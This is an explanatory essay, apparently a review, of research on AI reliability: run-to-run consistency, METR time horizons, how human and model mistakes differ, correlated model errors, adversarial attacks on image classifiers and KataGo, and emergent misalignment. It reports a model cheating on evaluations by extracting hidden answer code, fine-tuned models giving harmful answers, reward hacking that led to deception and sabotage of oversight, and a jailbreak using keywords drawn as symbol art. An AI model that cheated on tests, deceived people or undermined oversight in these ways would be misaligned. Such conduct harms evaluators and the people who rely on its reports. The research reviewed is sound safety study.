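
A programmer who can check results automatically might prefer the agent that scores 0.36, because a few retries will solve nearly everything. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds may prefer the consistent one, because the airline can learn which requests to send to a person. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends reporting success in every run, because it matters more than average success when an organisation relies on the same operation repeatedly.

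An agent that fails every task on every run scores a perfect 1.00 on this measure, so readers need to consider consistency together with accuracy. Chance also inflates the score when there are only five runs. The agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy rose substantially. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. They usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order.

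Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. The finding agrees with some of Hägele's results, but a small model may also look consistent because it reliably fails. Harder GAIA tasks made some agents less consistent and others more consistent.

Other kinds of reliability improved more. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

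Two benchmarks cover little of the work people give to agents, and 26 tasks is a small sample. If an agent's true success rate on tasks like those in τ-bench is 80%, its measured accuracy on 26 of them will have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The researchers also tested the models with only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, and a different set-up could change the results.

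### Models that are consistently wrong

A company might try to improve reliability by having a model check its own work, but this can help only if the model applies the same standard when it checks as when it writes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a test of whether ten models do this, using 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance. In one task, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and the same model was then asked to solve it. A self-consistent model would choose that answer.

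The researchers checked run-to-run variation separately by repeating 200 of their tests five times each. On average, 92.3% of a test's runs agreed with its most common result. Models can therefore be quite repeatable and still give inconsistent results when they switch from writing to judging.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared models' self-consistency with how often they repeated physician-confirmed medical mistakes associated with each concept, controlling for how well the models answered ordinary medical questions. More self-consistent models were more prone to these mistakes. A model scoring 0.1 higher on self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (regression coefficient 1.116). If there were no relationship, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3.6% of the time.

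However, the sample was only ten models, and the relationship held only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes (*p* = 0.66). The data are also observational, and some models may tend to approve whatever they see, which would make them look self-consistent and also let errors through. Much of the relationship came from one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model will write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. Models make a similar mistake when they advise patients about urgency, giving broadly correct advice but leaving out an important warning.

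The study shows that a hospital can't treat a model's approval of its own advice as an independent check. A doctor who has misunderstood a drug is likely to repeat the mistake when he rereads his own prescription, and a model may do the same. The study doesn't show that making a model more self-consistent would make it more dangerous.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), people and agents attempted 170 tasks, and the researchers recorded how long the people took. They then fitted a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the human completion time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted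 chance is 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes an agent's time horizon from how long it can work alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on those tasks would be at least 0.67, so most of the uncertainty was about which tasks it could do.

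In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following figures from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
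| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but a company that needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time could give it tasks of only a little over an hour. Its 50% horizon is nearly two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only about 40% longer, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is larger than a constant risk of failure would produce. If an agent had the same chance of ruining its work in every minute, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon (log 0.8/log 0.5). For Opus 4.6, that would be nearly four hours. Possible explanations are that agents fail on some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, or that the curve fits the data badly.

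METR has found some evidence of a bad fit. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. For recent models, reasonable alternative assumptions lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be 7.8 hours and its 80% horizon 2 hours 20 minutes. The second is 30% of the first, close to the ratio expected under a steady risk.

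Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had about 230 tasks then, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. To measure an agent's ability, METR needs some tasks the agent can do and some it can't, and the best agents now complete many of the longest. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". A model reported at 20 hours may therefore be no better than one reported at 15.

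Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. An agent could therefore go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

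Cheating can distort the results too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. Not every failure on a long task looks like a loss of direction, since a model that cheats this way is pursuing the highest score, even though neither METR nor OpenAI wanted it to cheat.

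Critics of Hägele and his colleagues cited METR's trend as evidence that agents are becoming more coherent. Longer horizons do show that agents stay on task better, or at least finish longer software tasks. But a model can fail less often while a larger share of its remaining error comes from variation, so the trend doesn't contradict the claim about error-incoherence. It is stronger evidence against the idea that small random errors must soon ruin any long piece of work, since agents evidently avoid or correct enough of their errors to finish many tasks that take a person hours.

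That conclusion applies mainly to software work with a clear test of success. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

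In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overestimate what agents can do at work because they favour clear-cut tasks. He cites data from inside OpenAI showing that the length of tasks AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

### The missing human comparison

None of these studies gave people the same repeated test as the models. The only human data in Hägele's paper come from the survey of opinions about coherence. The agent reliability tests had no human participants, and the physicians in the medical study confirmed the models' mistakes but did not take the tests. METR paid skilled people to attempt its tasks, but used their times to measure difficulty. It averages only the times of successful attempts, so a horizon does not show how often people failed or whether someone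 who succeeded once would succeed again.

The results therefore can't show whether models vary more than people. For instance, the 92.3% agreement in Mancoridis and Hitzig's repeated tests isn't comparable to the 66.9% of skin biopsies that pathologists put in the same class twice. Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests have only two possible results, while the pathologists chose among five classes on deliberately difficult slides.

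Researchers could compare programmers and models fairly by giving programmers the same SWE-bench repairs twice, several months apart. People would remember some of the tasks, so researchers might need to alter a few of them slightly. A person couldn't do 30 independent repeats, but two would be enough for a basic measure. With two attempts per task, outcome consistency is the share of tasks that either succeed or fail both times. Researchers could then directly compare a programmer and a model with the same accuracy, as long as the model also had only two attempts.

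## How people and models fail on the same tests

A few researchers have given people and models the same questions, or nearly the same, and their results can be used to check a claim about how the two differ. Schneier and his co-author, Nathan Sanders, say that language models make mistakes on almost any topic and with full confidence, while human mistakes cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. For example, they say someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus.

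Existing safeguards are designed for human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long get careless, and hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. Rotation would not help with a program, because it never tires. But Schneier and Sanders concede that some odd behaviour in models is more human than it looks. A model may answer differently when someone rewords a question, as people do in opinion polls. Pretending to be someone else can get a model to break its rules, and it works on people too. Other tricks would not fool a person. For example, one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as pictures made of typed symbols.

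### Wrong answers to the same puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes people and models made on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. Because solvers draw their answers cell by cell instead of choosing from a list, a wrong grid can show which rule they followed.

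The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people. After removing slips such as a single wrong cell, LeGris and colleagues had 6,261 different wrong grids from people. They also ran two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, ten times on 400 of the puzzles. They used GPT-OSS at three levels of reasoning effort, and the resulting four configurations produced 4,166 different wrong grids.

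The researchers then looked for a wrong rule that could have produced each wrong grid. They started with a short program that carries out the correct rule, had a language model propose changes to a few lines, and ran the changed program on the puzzle. If it drew the same wrong grid, to within a cell or two, they kept it as a possible explanation. In the blue and red puzzle, the most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

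Small edits to a correct program reproduced about half of people's wrong answers and slightly more than half of the models'. These mistakes look like the result of following a slightly wrong rule rather than random errors. A matching program doesn't prove that a person or model followed that rule, because different programs often draw the same grid. The mistakes that the edits didn't reproduce may include the strangest ones.

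People and models both oversimplified. On the 400 puzzles, the programs that reproduced people's mistakes were 19% shorter than the correct programs. The editing method tends to shorten programs anyway, but only by 5% when the researchers used it to reproduce correct answers. The models' mistakes also corresponded to shorter programs, especially at low reasoning effort. The most common mistake in every group was to apply the right operation but base it on the wrong feature, as in the rule about the rightmost shape. Among the mistakes that the method could reproduce, this kind made up 45% of people's and 43% to 64% of the models'.

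LeGris and colleagues next trained classifiers to guess whether a mistake came from a person or a model, based on which operations the edits had added or removed. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier rates a random machine mistake as more machine-like than a random human mistake on the same puzzle. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Three types of classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so they rated the machine mistake as more machine-like about two times in three.

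| Solver | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced by small edits | AUC for telling its mistakes from people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 63% | 0.74–0.77 |

For the two configurations that beat people, the classifiers did not reliably do better than chance. This may be because those configurations made fewer mistakes for the classifiers to learn from, or because the classifiers used only crude counts of operations. Still, between 10% and 16% of each configuration's mistakes involved an extra arithmetic step, compared with about 5% of people's. People more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step.

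People and models differed more in which puzzles they got wrong. The researchers ranked the puzzles by success rate for people and for each model configuration. The rank correlation between people and each configuration was 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. Among the configurations it was 0.49 to 0.82. Largely the same puzzles were hard for the different models, so their mistakes were not scattered at random. But a person relying on his own sense of difficulty would often fail to predict those mistakes, which is part of what Schneier and Sanders worry about.

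The comparison of mistakes leaves out responses with no usable grid, because LeGris and colleagues could not compare them with anything a person drew. These made up 411 of GPT-OSS's 1,153 wrong responses at high effort. The researchers also note that the most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so their results describe how weaker models fail.

### Everyday reasoning

ARC puzzles are unfamiliar to most people, so mistakes on them might be weak evidence about ordinary thinking. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday scenarios. In one, a bowl of soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Participants choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and badly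 when it was on the table.

People averaged 71%, and irrelevant details strongly affected their answers. 79% of people correctly said that coffee on a table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People were also better at reasoning about someone turning around south of Chicago than south of a painting, although turning around doesn't change the person's position in either case.

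Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, matched people's answers most closely. It averaged only 61%, but it did poorly on the same types of question as people did. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results correlated with people's at 0.89.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. A speaker who mentions a stove usually has a reason, so a listener can sensibly assume that Ali is heating the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. A model that learned from human writing would pick up the same assumptions, which could explain much of the agreement between people and models even if neither is reasoning badly.

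People also tended to repeat their mistakes. The researchers gave a second group of 70 people some of the questions again later in the same session, including ones they had answered wrongly. The odds of getting a question wrong the second time were about 3.8 times as high if the person had got it wrong the first time, so inattention and guessing can't explain most of the errors. This was a less demanding test of consistency than the pathologists' retest, which came months later.

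Studdiford and Lupyan switched off some of Gemma's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, to find out what made the models' answers resemble people's. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation between them, such as north or south. Switching off the object heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

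Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models give human-like answers by matching patterns and that people probably do the same. The experiment directly supports the claim about models, but they infer the claim about people from similar behaviour, since nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain.

The best models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were more accurate than people (71%), but their results predicted people's mistakes less well than Gemma's did. This is consistent with LeGris and colleagues' finding that classifiers had more trouble telling the better models' mistakes from people's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Studdiford and Lupyan compared which questions people and models missed, while LeGris and colleagues compared what the mistakes looked like on puzzles that both sometimes got wrong. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly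 can't share most of the mistakes of people who answer 71% correctly, even if its few remaining mistakes look human.

### Psychological tests and confidence

People and models can also make similar mistakes at very different rates. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In the Stroop test, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, which is harder when the two conflict, such as when "red" appears in blue. Conflicting words lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' average accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models often answered with the word instead of the ink colour.

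| Test | People | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the colour when the word conflicts with it | 92.5% correct | 55.5% correct |
| Saying whether a letter matches the one two steps earlier | 7.1% false alarms on ordinary letters | 32.8% |
| Repeating nine digits in order | 32.7% correct | 75.0% correct |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% correct | 61.1% correct |
| Recognising words from a list | 76.5% false alarms on closely related words | 45.1% |

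The models had the digits in front of them throughout, so the results don't measure memory. Models that could repeat nine digits often failed to reverse three, which a person who could repeat nine would hardly ever do. This fits Schneier's view that a model can make mistakes well short of the limit of its abilities. People, however, were much more likely than models to falsely remember a word because it was related to words on the list.

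Larger models did better on some of these tests. Conflicting words in the Stroop test hurt the performance of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters only slightly more than they hurt people's. But these models still gave many more false alarms than people on the letter test.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether models know when they are likely to be wrong. On a set of two-choice knowledge questions, people were right 72% of the time and their average confidence was 79%. Models were right 66% of the time and their average confidence was 86%. The researchers also calculated the chance that a random correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It was 71% for people and 57% for models, and would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

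For most of the models, Hou and colleagues could read the probabilities that the network gave to the two possible answers. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did, and about as well as people's ratings did. A developer with access to them could give users a more useful warning than the model's stated confidence.

In another test, the models classified strings of letters and made either a small or a large bet on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, classified 87% of the strings correctly but always made the small bet. It was probably favoring a label rather than betting cautiously, because when the researchers changed which label stood for which bet, most models kept choosing the same label.

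No people took the text versions of these tests, so some differences between people and models may come from how Hou and colleagues adapted them. The original Stroop test, for example, has time pressure and real colours, whereas the models read a written label for the colour. Only three of the models reasoned at length before answering, and the researchers tested no closed models such as GPT or Claude. The results are strong evidence about small models that answer immediately, but weaker evidence about the systems most companies use.

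### Equal scores, different mistakes

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with more capable models. They collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether an assistant's message is deceptive. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time.

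Their similar scores came partly from different questions:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If people and Sonnet erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 13% of questions (0.375 × 0.347). They were both wrong on 22%, so they shared many mistakes. On questions that the researchers had held back for testing, errors were more strongly correlated between two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), than between people and a model (0.41). To tell whether models are more alike than people are, researchers would also need the correlation between two separate committees of people.

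The near tie in accuracy is weak evidence about people and models in general. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, to leave room for people to help. The online workers were also not specialists.

On the held-back questions, Sonnet's mistakes clustered by subject, as people's did, though partly in different subjects. This is evidence against Schneier's claim that AI mistakes are spread evenly across subjects. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 46.6% on detecting deception to 84.5% on bias and fairness, while people's ranged from 37.9% on bias and fairness to 84.7% on the robot's instructions.

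Mistakes within a topic were also consistent in direction. On robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, Sonnet was too permissive. It accepted 48 unsafe instructions that people correctly refused, and the reverse happened only twice. People were too cautious on the same tasks, refusing 15 safe instructions that Sonnet correctly accepted, and the reverse happened once. When judging reports about insider trading, people correctly recognized 31 honest messages that Sonnet called deceptive. A company that knew about these tendencies could send the relevant cases to a person.

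Stated confidence was a more useful sign of correctness in these models than in the ones Hou and colleagues tested. Sonnet had a 73% chance of giving a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, and Gemini had a 68% chance. For the human committees, the chance that members agreed more on a correct answer than on a wrong one was 64%. Agreement among three people is a different measure from one person's stated confidence, but it is a signal an organisation might use. On this evidence, we can no longer assume that a model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

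Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would be right on 78% of questions. Nobody has found a good way to make that choice yet. Shi and colleagues tested rules based on confidence in 260 combinations of settings. On average, the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the two was better alone.

People who saw the model's suggestions also made mistakes more like the model's. When people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose on the questions it got right. The study did not establish that the suggestions caused the change, but the result suggests that a hospital should have its pathologist record a diagnosis before seeing the program's.

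### Models that share mistakes

Many organisations would rather check one model with another than pay a person to do it, but two models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case involving Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection of tests, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

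They also found that more accurate models tended to make errors that were more alike, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. If this continues, a second model will become less useful for checking the first as models improve, although there will also be fewer mistakes to catch.

Voting among many models has the same problem. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a vote of 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, so using that model alone would have been better for anyone who knew which one it was. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

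Some pairs of models share far fewer mistakes than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap by running each model five times on every question and comparing each run of one model with each run of the other. The score is the number of pairs of runs in which both give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong.

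Suppose that one model gives the wrong answer C on three of its five runs, another gives C on two of its five, and both are right on the rest. Of the 25 pairings of their runs, both models answer C in 3 × 2 = 6. Both are right in 2 × 3 = 6, so at least one is wrong in the other 19. The score is the share of those 19 in which both give the same wrong answer, which is 6/19, or about 0.32. Four real pairs of models, tested on difficult science questions, had scores from 0.021 to 0.465. An organisation that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore measure how often the two models fail together, because models with different brand names can still make the same mistakes.

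### Images made to fool a network

These tests all use questions written for ordinary purposes, but researchers can also search for the inputs on which a system does worst. In a 2014 paper, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier give it a completely wrong label.

A simplified case shows why such small changes can work. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of about 150,000 numbers. A simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "ostrich". If the weights are all the same size but differ in sign, random changes to the numbers mostly cancel out. Someone who knows the weights can raise every number with a positive weight and lower every number with a negative one, so that every change raises the score. The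 total effect is then nearly 390 times (about √150,000) as large as the typical effect of random changes of the same size. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker can calculate which way to change each number in much the same way.

These images can also influence people, though much less. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second, and the alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example, even when the picture showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than they would have by chance.

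Neither experiment led people to make the classifiers' error of confidently mistaking one clearly visible object for another. But the researchers had designed the alterations to fool networks. If they could have calculated the best alterations for fooling a human brain, the effect on people might have been larger.

The usual defence is to add altered images to the training data. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that this was somewhat effective but expensive, and that the best image classifiers of the time could still be fooled.

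### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang and his colleagues wanted to know whether a system far better than people would have weaknesses of this kind. They chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had already faced an opponent that was trying to beat it.

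The researchers trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When choosing a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass when passing would end the game and lose it. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

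| Positions KataGo examines before each move | Share of games the second adversary won |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions. An adversary program beats it, though training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary is otherwise bad at Go, and even amateurs can beat it.

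Wang and colleagues found that human experts could learn the ring strategy and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. The adversarial program also beat other strong Go programs it had never trained against. A weakness in one program can therefore be common to a whole type of program.

Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including a different kind of network and repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which won with other versions of the ring strategy. Later Go programs may be harder to beat this way.

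KataGo still makes far fewer mistakes than people in ordinary games. A million test games against professionals might never have revealed the problem, because professionals had no reason to play so strangely. KataGo's failure rate depends on its opponent, and it rose as soon as people learned the trick.

### Why people are harder to search

A researcher looking for a model's worst mistakes can reset it after every test, which no psychologist can do with a person. A researcher who also has the weights can calculate which changes will do the most damage. Wang and colleagues did not need to look at KataGo's weights, though they could run its network on any position they liked.

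Suppose a person and a model each make an absurd mistake on one picture in 100,000. A psychologist who shows the person 1,000 pictures has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999^1,000) of seeing one. A researcher who runs a million pictures through the model should find about ten. The model would look much stranger than the person, although the two are equally reliable.

People have long searched for each other's weaknesses, but slowly. Magicians draw an audience's attention away from a hand, and fraudsters frighten people into transferring their savings by pretending to call from the bank. These tricks work on many people, so humans have shared failures too, though nobody knows how many more a faster search would find.

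The unevenness doesn't always favour people, and some of it reflects a real difference in reliability. KataGo lost to the ring strategy repeatedly because its network did not change between games. A professional who lost a large ring of stones would look out for rings in the next game and might warn other players. A developer can update a model, but until then anyone who knows the trick can reuse it. This is a greater risk for a program that approves payments than for one that reads biopsies, because many people would profit from a wrongly approved payment and very few from a wrong diagnosis.

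## How narrow training changes alter behaviour elsewhere

Updating a model to remove one fault may introduce another, because training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. If neural networks resemble ecosystems or road systems, as some AI safety researchers believe, changing one part should sometimes have unexpected effects elsewhere. Researchers test this by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) and then asking it about subjects the examples don't cover.

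### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code that had a security flaw, and no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers first reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in February 2025, and later in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

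Researchers measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer for harm and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three comparison models did not show similar behaviour. The researchers trained one on secure code and another on examples of complying with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Since the code was identical, they think the assistant's apparent intent made the difference.

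This last comparison now looks less clear-cut. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers after training on openly requested insecure code, as long as the test questions included cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was educational.

Fine-tuning a model on number sequences can also make it give misaligned answers to other questions. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue thousands of number sequences. They then fine-tuned another copy on these sequences, leaving out the instruction to be evil. Many of the sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

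### Replications and failures to replicate

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result from training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot bad examples.

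How often a model misbehaves depends a lot on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked its eight questions because they produced interesting answers. The rate of misbehaviour was 20% on those questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and that the speaker would go looking for the other person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

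One study compared versions of each model fine-tuned on insecure code with versions fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from any general damage caused by fine-tuning. GPT-4o again became misaligned. But of 12 openly available models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models generally changed more (correlation 0.67).

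Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For nearly every dataset they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, the size of the change is

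(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

A model that deceives users in 50% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards scores 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A score of 1 would mean it misbehaves every time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average change | Change in deception | Ability tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
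| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Model size made no clear difference here, but none of these models has more than 70 billion parameters, so the results don't contradict a link that appears mainly above 200 billion. The two studies also agree about insecure code, because the models Domingues and colleagues trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. Those models did become more discriminatory, but the questions did not reveal this.

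Some of Ministral's bad answers may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8's result may have a technical cause. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additions, and in Qwen3.8 those additions covered only part of an unusual network. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance differences between runs could change the ranking.

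### Models that learn to cheat

Developers wouldn't deliberately train a commercial model on insecure code, but they do reward models for passing tests, and a model may learn to pass them by cheating, an example of Goodhart's law. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, in training similar to that used for the company's products, went on to misbehave more widely. Earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

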